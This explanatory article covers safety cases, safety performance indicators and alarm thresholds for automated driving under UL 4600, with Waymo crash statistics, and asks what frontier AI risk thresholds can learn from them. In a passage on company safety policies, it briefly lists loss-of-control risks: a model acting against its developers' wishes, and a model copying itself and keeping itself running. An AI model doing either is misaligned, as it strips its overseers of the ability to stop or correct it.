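# Automated driving safety indicators as a model for frontier AI risk indicators

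## Safety cases, indicators and thresholds in driving and in frontier AI

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver within stated conditions, such as in one city at moderate speeds. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers in both fields must decide whether a system is safe enough to release before they have seen much of how it behaves in use, and both now use measurements and thresholds to do so. Automated driving engineers write an argument that the vehicle is safe and attach measured indicators to its claims. If an indicator breaches its threshold, the claim has failed. Frontier AI developers define levels of dangerous ability and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. The driving method is older, and several engineers and policy writers have asked what frontier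 AI developers could learn from it.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

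Philip Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021) gives a small example involving pedestrians. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim is that the system avoids pedestrians. It has two sub-claims: the system detects pedestrians, and it steers around those it detects or stops if it cannot. Each sub-claim needs evidence. For detection, engineers might run the perception software on recorded street scenes and count the people it misses. For steering and stopping, they might simulate pedestrians stepping off the kerb at various distances. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels, in this case that a vehicle that detects a person and then gives way will not hit that person. The scope might be city streets in daylight, and the same evidence would then not support a claim about motorways at night.

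Even this toy case is incomplete, because neither sub-claim mentions time. A vehicle could detect every pedestrian, but some of them half a second too late, and pass both tests while the top claim is false. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) list this kind of incomplete breakdown as a standard gap in safety cases, along with weak evidence and assumptions that stop holding once the vehicle is on the road. They also note that claims near the bottom of the tree of claims fail more often than those near the top, but that these failures do less damage because other safety mechanisms and margins absorb them. This matters for measurement because a missed detection in one camera frame is usually harmless but is still a warning.

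Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics objected that a company could obey every rule without assessing its system as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report that some engineers think safety cases give false comfort, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

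### What a measurement can and cannot tell

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already occurred, such as injury crashes per million miles. A leading indicator is available before harm occurs, such as the share of pedestrians that the software fails to detect. *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2018) summarises a report in which the research institute RAND made this distinction for automated vehicles. RAND described leading measures as proxies that correlate with safety and lagging measures as the outcomes themselves. It also asked that any measure be hard to manipulate, which is sensible when the company that wants to release the vehicle also does the measuring.

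Lagging indicators are more trustworthy than leading ones, but they arrive too late to inform the decision to release. *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)* (2020), a short essay on self-driving cars, explains that engineers who know the ratio of minor to severe crashes can predict severe crashes by counting minor ones. But the known ratio comes from human drivers, and a machine's mistakes may follow a different pattern. The essay's main warning is against choosing measures because they are easy to collect. Using a leading indicator requires an argument that it predicts the outcome. Companies do rely on leading evidence in practice. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025), for example, has published the twelve acceptance criteria it checks before its driving system goes on the road.

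A count of harms means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which the harm could have happened. For traffic, the usual unit is the vehicle mile. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, reports 44,525 American road deaths in 1976 and 39,345 in 2024. Americans drove much further in 2024, about 3.3 trillion miles, so the death rate fell far more than the total, from 3.35 to 1.20 per 100 million miles. The paper also points out that the crash reports operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, do not have to include mileage, so nobody can compute a crash rate from those reports alone.

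A record without deaths is also stronger evidence of safety the more miles it covers. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as the average American driver, and fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, it would average 0.12 deaths over 10 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.12), or about 89%, so ten million miles without a death does very little to distinguish an excellent fleet from an ordinary one. Over 250 million miles, the fleet would average three deaths, and the chance of seeing none would drop to e^(−3), or about 5%. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, told The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that statisticians want about 250 million miles of commercial driving before they compare a fleet with human drivers.

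Engineers need a threshold to judge whether a measured rate supports a safety claim. Suppose that the perception software misses one pedestrian in 5,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many pedestrians the vehicle meets in a day, how often the next camera frame catches a person the last one missed, and how many collisions the top claim allows. Engineers can use these factors to set a limit. If the limit is one in 20,000, a rate of one in 5,000 means that the claim that the system detects pedestrians well enough is false. Safety engineers call a measured quantity, together with its threshold and its claim, a safety performance indicator (SPI).

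### What frontier AI developers measure

A frontier model has no single task and no mapped area of operation. It may draft a contract for one user and debug a power company's software for another. The harms that worry developers most are also much larger than those of a car crash. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic" for damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives, hundreds of billions of dollars, or a serious disruption of the social and political order. There is no series of such events to count, and no agreed unit of exposure to divide them by. Conversations, users or hours of unsupervised work could serve as the unit, but it is unclear whether the risk grows in proportion to any of them.

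Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, often on a dangerous task. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that itself tests models, describes how Anthropic assessed the biological risk of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The company ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions. Such tests can make a model look safer than it is if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do. Seven of the twelve company policies in METR's survey address this problem.

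A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, contains no number. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and that such thresholds leave room for judgement, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely more on benchmark scores. At most companies, someone therefore has to decide whether test results show the ability that the policy describes. An engineer comparing a miss rate with a limit doesn't have to make that decision, although setting the limit took plenty of judgement.

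The policies cover many of the same dangers. Most track AI help with biological and chemical weapons, often together with radiological and nuclear ones, and most track cyberattacks. Many also track AI that speeds up AI research, because other dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, appears under several names. xAI and the Korean company Naver use that term, Google DeepMind refers to misalignment, and Magic lists a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

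These policies apply to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case would also have to defend the policy, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. Showing this is much harder than showing that the company followed its own rules.

### From UL 4600 to the laws of 2025 and 2026

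The driving standard, UL 4600, originated in the months after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The following month, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research spoke about automated vehicles at an event of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American standards body, and a standards manager there began planning a new standard with him, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL published it on April 1, 2020, with Koopman as the lead technical contributor. Its 281 pages set rules for the safety case but do not require any particular sensor or test. They include long lists of things a company might have forgotten, down to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. A third edition in March 2023 added automated trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous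 Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

Governments later took up the same approach. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's main requirements as a safety case, a safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs about the forum's March session, the drafters had chosen to rely on these more than on strict tests with pass marks.

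Frontier AI has a shorter history. Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR listed twelve published policies. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds and how they assess them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's legislators wrote thresholds into law only about two years after the first voluntary policy, before anyone had much experience of how well thresholds work.

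### Who has drawn lessons from self-driving cars

The best-known argument for learning from cars is Cummings's IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which sets out five lessons. Cummings, now at George Mason University, has served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Her premise is that driving software and language models both work by statistical guessing from training data, and so will fail in similar ways.

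Cummings's first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it stays hidden until something triggers it. The second is that failures are hard to foresee. By May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints of Teslas braking hard for no visible reason, and the cause was still not settled when Cummings wrote. The third is that the systems cope badly with uncertainty. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn because it had wrongly predicted what an oncoming car would do, and the car hit it. The fourth is that models need maintenance. In March 2023 another Cruise vehicle ran into an articulated bus after its software estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the correct laser readings. The fifth is that automation can affect the whole system, as when twenty Cruise cars lost their connection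 and jammed a street. Cummings opposes a ban or a pause, but concludes that companies should not police themselves and that regulators should set operating boundaries and issue permits.

The bus crash is the most useful of these cases for thinking about indicators, because an assumption about the world had stopped being true unnoticed, and monitoring is meant to catch such changes. The lesson about uncertainty holds up less well today. Cummings wrote in 2023 that language models lack real knowledge, and their abilities have grown greatly since. A deeper problem with the comparison is that all her examples are machines failing at their jobs, whereas a model that helps someone build a weapon has succeeded at what its user asked. Leading indicators in driving mostly count errors, but capability evaluations measure competence, so a better score can mean more danger.

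One idea from her interview with The Deep View holds up despite this objection. She says that computer vision struggles with the rotating lights of emergency vehicles and that nobody knows how to fix this. But a car can still recognise a fire engine by other means and pull over until it has gone. Such a rule can work without a fix for the underlying problem, as long as there is a reliable sign that the system has entered conditions it cannot handle and a safe response to that sign.

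*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses the organisation behind the Tempe death, drawing on the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. Uber had data on how attentively the people supervising its test cars were working, but its managers rarely reviewed it, which is a discouraging precedent for indicators. The Board blamed an inadequate safety culture. Koopman argues in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* that the lessons robotaxi companies did and did not learn apply to anything with AI in it.

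Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. Congress failed to pass two bills on automated vehicles in 2017, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but argue that earlier adoption of automated vehicles would have saved many lives. For AI, they want national rules that stop states from regulating the development of models, and they want policy to follow real-world results instead of speculative fears. Their argument has force for cars, because road deaths are frequent and people can compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers. It transfers poorly to catastrophic risk, where the first real-world result might be the catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*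 (2025) takes a more workable view, that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA argues in its textbook that the harms of self-driving vehicles are fairly well defined and fall to existing regulators, while those of frontier AI range from national security to the economy and have no established regulator. Engineers working on self-driving vehicles can link an indicator to a safety claim, act when it crosses a threshold, and check crash records years later to see whether they chose the right indicator. Which of these steps can frontier AI developers adopt, and what could they use in place of crash records?

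## The safety performance indicator in the UL 4600 standard

The 2020 edition of UL 4600 described a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a performance metric specifically related to safety, which could cover almost any useful measurement. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed narrowing this to "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim", where the claim belongs to a safety case. Ratiu and colleagues quote the same wording from the 2023 edition, so the standard has since adopted the narrower meaning.

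### What each part of the definition means

The metric often measures the vehicle's performance, such as incidents per million kilometres. It can also measure the work of the people who build and maintain the vehicle, such as mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code. Koopman's other examples include how often cars enter the buffer zone around pedestrians and how often several sensors fail together.

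"Supported by evidence" means that the values are measured, not derived from theory. An engineer may calculate that a brake controller will fail once in ten million hours, and the safety case may rely on that figure, but the calculation is not an SPI. A count of actual failures in the fleet can be an SPI, and it will show whether the calculation was right.

The right threshold depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians. If a laser sensor on the same car also misses 1%, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, about one pedestrian in 10,000 goes undetected by both. If both sensors fail in heavy rain, the figure could be much closer to one in 100. A miss rate of 1% may therefore be harmless in one car and dangerous in another. Koopman and Kane call it an SPI violation when a metric fails to meet its threshold.

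"Conditioning a claim" means that a violation of the indicator's threshold shows the claim to be false. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also fail while its indicator stays within the threshold. A good result therefore supports the claim but doesn't prove it. For example, an indicator that counts missed pedestrians in daylight would not reveal that the software had stopped detecting them at night.

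Under this definition, an SPI tests the engineers' argument as well as the car. The engineers believed a claim would always be true, and the indicator shows whether they overlooked a reason it might fail or made a false assumption about the world.

### Ride smoothness and on-board monitors

Koopman and Kane give cornering smoothness as an example of a measure that fails this test. Passengers care about it, so it is a key performance indicator (KPI), the usual business term for a measure of how well a product does its job. Jerky cornering may or may not be associated with poor control, and therefore with crashes. Cornering smoothness remains a KPI unless it has a threshold and a safety claim depends on it.

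A limit on jerkiness could become an SPI. Suppose the safety case claims that the steering keeps the car within 20 cm of its planned path, and engineers find that cornering becomes jerky whenever the car strays further. The limit would then test a safety claim. *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis supervised partly at the chip maker NXP, includes comfort metrics in a set of SPIs. By Koopman and Kane's definition, these metrics qualify as SPIs only if a breach would show that some safety claim is false.

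An SPI also differs from an on-board monitor, which is software that watches one car and stops it if something goes wrong. The monitor has to act within moments, using what that car can sense, whereas an SPI violation may only be visible months later, in the records of the whole fleet. The two can overlap. If a car's main computer crashes, the car may pull over at once, and the crash also adds to the fleet's count of computer failures. But suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, and one car has such an incident. It may be the one the safety case allows, or the start of a trend. Stopping the car doesn't show which, so engineers have to check how far the fleet has driven and how many other such incidents it has had.

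### A fleet with a budget of one incident per 100 million km

Even with the fleet's records, it is hard to tell bad luck from a false safety claim. Suppose a fleet with the budget just described drives 200 million km in a year, and the incident is a car mounting the kerb. If the true rate equals the budget, engineers should expect two incidents, but there may be more or fewer. When incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents as e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 2, the chance of five or more is 5.3%, and the chance of six or more is 1.7%.

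Now suppose the true rate is twice the budget, so λ = 4. The table shows how four alarm settings would perform over one year.

| Incidents that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate is on budget | Chance of an alarm if the rate is double the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |

An alarm set at six rarely goes off when nothing is wrong, but it misses a doubled rate about four years in five. Setting it at three catches a doubled rate in three years out of four, but also causes a false alarm in about one year in three when the rate hasn't changed. The yearly counts are too small for any setting to keep both false alarms and missed increases low.

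A safety case with 100 indicators like this one, each with its alarm at six, would produce one or two false alarms a year even if every claim were true. Investigating false alarms takes time, and engineers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. Late detection leads to more incidents, in this case two extra a year until someone notices.

More driving makes a doubled rate easier to detect. Over a billion kilometres, the budget allows ten incidents, and an alarm set at eighteen would go off by chance only 1.4% of the time and catch a doubled rate 70% of the time. But by then a fleet with a doubled rate would have had about twenty incidents, ten more than its budget. Counting a more common event is faster. If near misses with kerbs happen 100 times as often as cars mounting them, engineers can learn as much from near misses in 10 million km as from mountings in a billion. This only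 works if more near misses mean more mountings, and checking that requires crash records.

The example also shows a difficulty with the definition. Six incidents in a year are strong evidence that the long-run rate is over budget, but they don't prove it, so a violation here can't simply falsify the claim. Koopman and Kane allow results other than true and false if the safety case uses a logic that can handle them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) provides such a logic, which gives each claim a degree of belief, a degree of disbelief and a remainder of uncertainty.

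Herd and colleagues tried the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. The monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the software misses at least half of the cones in range. With r good frames and s violations, belief that the indicator holds is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Ten good frames give 83% belief, while seven good frames and three violations give 58% belief and 25% disbelief. The method then updates confidence in the claim itself, raising it slowly while there are no violations and cutting it immediately after one, more sharply than ordinary Bayesian statistics would. To keep operators from overreacting, Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a minimum period or number of observations. A longer minimum reduces false alarms but delays detection,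 and they acknowledge that good thresholds may take extensive tuning.

### What should follow a violation

Suppose the kerb alarm goes off. Nobody knows why, and the cars are still on the road, so it makes sense to restrict operation while the engineers investigate. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions ranging from lowering speeds, to keeping the cars out of certain areas, to grounding the fleet. How fast the company must act depends on how much the risk has grown and on the size of the fleet, because a large fleet soon drives far enough for another incident to occur.

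The engineers then look for the false assumption. Perhaps the safety case assumed that the cars' maps were never more than a week old, and a supplier had stopped sending updates. To repair the system, the engineers would restore the updates and prevent the cars from driving on old maps. In other cases, the repair might be new software, more training data or more frequent maintenance. The argument in the safety case also needs repair, because it relied on a supplier without any check and may do so elsewhere. The engineers should also ask why they had no earlier warning, which an indicator of map age would have given them.

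Sometimes only the argument needs to change. If engineers set a limit on missed pedestrians when the car had one camera, and later added a laser sensor, they may be able to show that a higher miss rate is now safe. But a company under commercial pressure can use the same reasoning to explain away any violation, so a new threshold needs evidence at least as good as the evidence for the old one.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), bases the operator's response on how the estimated probability of an accident compares with a target. If the estimate rises above the target, the operator should stop and redesign. If it rises but stays below the target, the operator can strengthen a safeguard or accept the extra risk.

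Engineers also use a much more sensitive trigger for a much milder response, which is to re-estimate the rate. They multiply the budgeted rate by the amount of new activity, round to the nearest whole number, and re-estimate if the incident count exceeds the result. For the kerb fleet the result is two, so a third incident triggers a re-estimate. That would happen by chance in about one year in three, but recalculating takes little effort. A company can use a low trigger for recalculating and a high one for grounding the fleet.

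It is also difficult to tell whether a repair has worked. A fleet whose incident rate has returned to the budgeted level has a 37% chance of driving its next 100 million km without an incident, while a fleet still at double that rate has a 14% chance. An incident-free record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, so engineers also need to test the repair directly.

### What the standard requires and what it leaves open

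The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still listed as current in catalogue listings from June 2026. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, UL published the second edition in March 2022 and expected to update the standard about once a year. Engineers still use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), for example, combines it with an international standard for automated driving.

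Ratiu and colleagues list the standard's requirements and recommendations for developers who use SPIs. A developer must build the SPIs into the safety case, collect violations together with the underlying data, and improve the vehicle in response. It may not rely on lagging indicators alone. When it updates the software, it must consider whether the SPIs need updating too. It must also record which version of the system each measurement came from. Comparing what the leading measures predicted with the harm that the lagging measures later recorded is only "highly recommended", as is measuring the company's safety culture. It is odd that the comparison is not mandatory, because it is the most direct test of whether the leading measures work.

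*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the standard requires developers to give at least two measures for perception software: the rate at which it misses real objects and the rate at which it reports objects that are not there. Developers can add other measures and have some freedom in choosing their evidence. The review used a draft of the standard that UL had put to a vote.

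The standard also leaves the amount of testing to the developer and, according to UL, sets no fixed number of test miles. The developer has to argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is good enough, both for the first vehicle and for each software update.

UL 4600 allows the most freedom in how safety itself is defined. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk, as determined by the safety case. Whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what counts as safe and has to show that the vehicle meets that definition. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks instead of judging each one separately. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to its lists of things to consider.

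### Arguing that the indicators are good enough

UL 4600 and the writing about it give many examples of SPIs, but Ratiu and colleagues found that they often don't explain why a set of SPIs would keep a vehicle safe. They set out this missing reasoning as a safety argument. Its top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it: the indicators cover the safety case well enough, the company collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds adequately. Coverage means that lagging indicators capture every loss, incident and near miss of the whole vehicle, that leading indicators give enough warning to act, and that SPIs monitor every important part of the safety case.

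They then raise eleven objections to their own argument, some of them serious. The world may be too varied for any set of indicators to be sufficient. A safety case is also too large for every claim to have an indicator, so some claims will fail without warning. Even a correct warning may come too late, or engineers may not find its cause.

Their answer is eight "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the other indicators are working. One detects a loss that happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another detects a second violation of the same indicator before engineers have finished analysing the first, a sign that the team can't keep up. Others detect violations whose cause nobody can find and violations that return after a repair. If six cars mounted the kerb and no lower-level indicator had been violated, the company would know that its leading indicators had a gap, as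 well as that its cars had a problem.

Meta-SPIs are a sensible addition because they let a company count surprises. But the one that detects losses that came without warning works only after a loss, so it cannot reveal a gap that has not yet caused one. Ratiu and colleagues describe the set as a starting point and leave its validation to future work.

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) describes a method developers can use to look for gaps before release. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy object that engineers often monitor whatever data are available, or rely on judgement alone. In their method, engineers go through the safety case item by item and ask what could happen on the road to make each item untrue. For each answer, they decide what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what will trigger a response.

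For example, the claim that the test vehicle is representative of the vehicles on the road could become untrue if someone changes the vehicles after release, so the engineers monitor change reports. The claim that the software detects objects well enough could fail if performance on the road is worse than in testing, so they count missed detections across the fleet. Every indicator on the resulting list has a stated reason, and an outsider can see which claims have no indicator. However, the method only finds problems that the engineers can foresee, and unforeseen problems can look ordinary afterwards, as when Cruise's software mishandled a bus in 2023.

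Some claims lack a good indicator for the more practical reason that a car can't easily count the pedestrians it failed to detect. Herd and colleagues could count missed cones because their simulator stored every cone's position. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests substitutes for a car on a real street, such as the perception software's own estimate of its uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. Disagreement between sensors is another possible substitute. Anyone who uses one of these substitutes has to add a claim to the safety case that the substitute varies with the number of missed pedestrians.

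### How aviation engineers connect measurements to risk

Aviation engineers used SPIs before carmakers did, but mainly for aircraft in operation. UL 4600 also uses them for design and development. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposed that a safety case should change over a system's life as operating data come in. An SPI violation shows which claim has failed but not how much more dangerous the system has become, and Denney and Pai's later work addresses this limitation.

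Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, attach indicators both to the argument and to a model of how accidents happen. The model traces chains of events from a first fault to an accident, with safeguards along the way, and gives each event and safeguard a probability. They also make exposure an explicit part of an indicator, alongside the metric and the threshold. A threshold of "at most two failures" is only meaningful with an exposure, such as "in ten runs".

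Denney and Pai's invented example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along the centreline of a runway. One safeguard switches the camera system off when it performs badly. The safeguard failed in eight of 32 test runs, so it worked 75% of the time. Denney and Pai set its limit at two failures in ten runs. This limit is strict, because a safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed it in about 47% of sets of ten runs, and each of those would be a false alarm.

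The operators in the example then let the aircraft stray for longer before the safeguard acts, because they want to free the runway sooner. The safeguard fails in four of the next ten runs. Adding these runs to the earlier tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. The modelled probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. This is about one and a half times the approved risk, but it is still in the approval process's "low" category. The operators then delay the emergency braking too, and the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000. That is about fifteen times the approved level and above the permitted maximum, although no aircraft has left the runway.

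Engineers call this gradual loosening practical drift. Each change looks reasonable, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with motorway traffic when everyone is speeding. They propose tracking the ratio of current to approved risk over time, so that a steady rise is visible before the ratio crosses a limit.

The approach gives operators much more information than a single failed indicator would, but it needs a trustworthy model. Many of the probabilities begin as estimates, and the prototype software uses only their average values, so it does not show how uncertain the final figure is. Denney and Pai accept that people may doubt such calculations for very rare events. They see the ratio as a partial answer, since it measures change and depends less on an accurate estimate of absolute risk.

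They also check that the indicators and the argument match. Every quantity that the argument relies on should have an indicator, and the argument should explain why each indicator matters. A program can compare the two and find a mismatch when either changes. Ratiu and colleagues worry about claims that have no indicators. This check would expose some of those claims, but only ones that contain something measurable.

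In their earlier slides, Denney and colleagues show the effect of live data by colouring each claim green, orange or red. They offer a strict rule, under which one red sub-claim turns the claim above it red, and a permissive rule, under which one green sub-claim prevents this. The permissive rule is hard to defend when a claim needs all its sub-claims to be true. For example, a car that can't detect pedestrians won't avoid them, however well it avoids obstacles, so its safety case should show red.

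### Thresholds set by the developer, and voluntary adoption

All of these methods take the threshold as given, and under UL 4600 the developer sets it. If the company in the kerb example had allowed three incidents per 100 million km instead of one, it would have expected six in a year, and a fleet with four would have looked comfortably safe despite having double the number originally budgeted. Better statistics cannot correct a budget that was too generous from the start. In the aviation work, by contrast, regulators and the approval process generally establish the acceptable level of risk, and engineers derive the limits for each safeguard from it.

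An outsider would find it hard to judge a developer's choices. Schubert and colleagues assume that robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox have set procedures for selecting their performance indicators, but they could not find any that were public. UL 4600 helps because it requires a written argument, where an assessor can look for the reason behind a threshold. The standard allows both self-assessment and independent assessment, but it is voluntary, so it does not by itself oblige any company to undergo either.

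## How crash records test leading indicators for robotaxis

A robotaxi company has to choose its leading indicators and their thresholds before it knows whether they predict crashes. It can later test both choices against crash records. Suppose engineers calculate that a fleet will hit somebody at most once in ten million miles if it overlooks fewer than one pedestrian in 20,000. If the fleet stays within the one-in-20,000 limit but hits somebody every two million miles, either the limit is too loose or the measure leaves out something important. If the fleet often exceeds the limit but hits almost nobody, the limit may be stricter than necessary.

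Waymo is a useful case because it publishes both its approach to safety cases and its crash record. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the approach but gives no results. In this approach, the acceptance criteria are based on SPIs at several points in the chain of causes that can lead to a crash. The criteria cover hazards in the system's architecture, in how the car drives and in how the service operates. The safety case applies to the whole ride service, including the remote staff who respond to requests from the cars.

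Waymo says it uses its crash data to validate the safety case after deployment. But its website compares the fleet's crash rates with those of human drivers, not with the rates the company expected before release. Readers therefore can't tell from the website how well the leading indicators predicted crash rates.

### How many miles it takes to judge a fatality rate

The standard calculation comes from *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of RAND. It gives the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

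Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so F = 0.0000000109. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. ln(0.05) is about −3.00, so n is about 3.00/F, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With the 2024 death rate, the same formula gives the 250 million miles that Cummings quotes.

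This is the most favourable case, since a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and a safer fleet would need even longer because its deaths would be rarer. Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before release and would need other kinds of evidence.

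At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. The formula requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low to judge them. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a service whose published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

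The formula also assumes that the risk per mile never changes, but Waymo keeps replacing its software. Miles driven by an old release are good evidence about the current one only if the current one is at least as safe. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but a fault in the latest release could take a long time to show up in the average.

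### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

Waymo counts every crash of a given severity that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault. Its researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes.

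They also count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A company that compared its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make its fleet look twice as dangerous as it was.

The table shows the results through June 2026, with counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

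| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even in the last row, which has only three Waymo crashes, the data rule out a Waymo crash rate close to the human rate. Treating the human benchmark as known makes little difference, because human drivers cover so many miles that almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the Waymo data.

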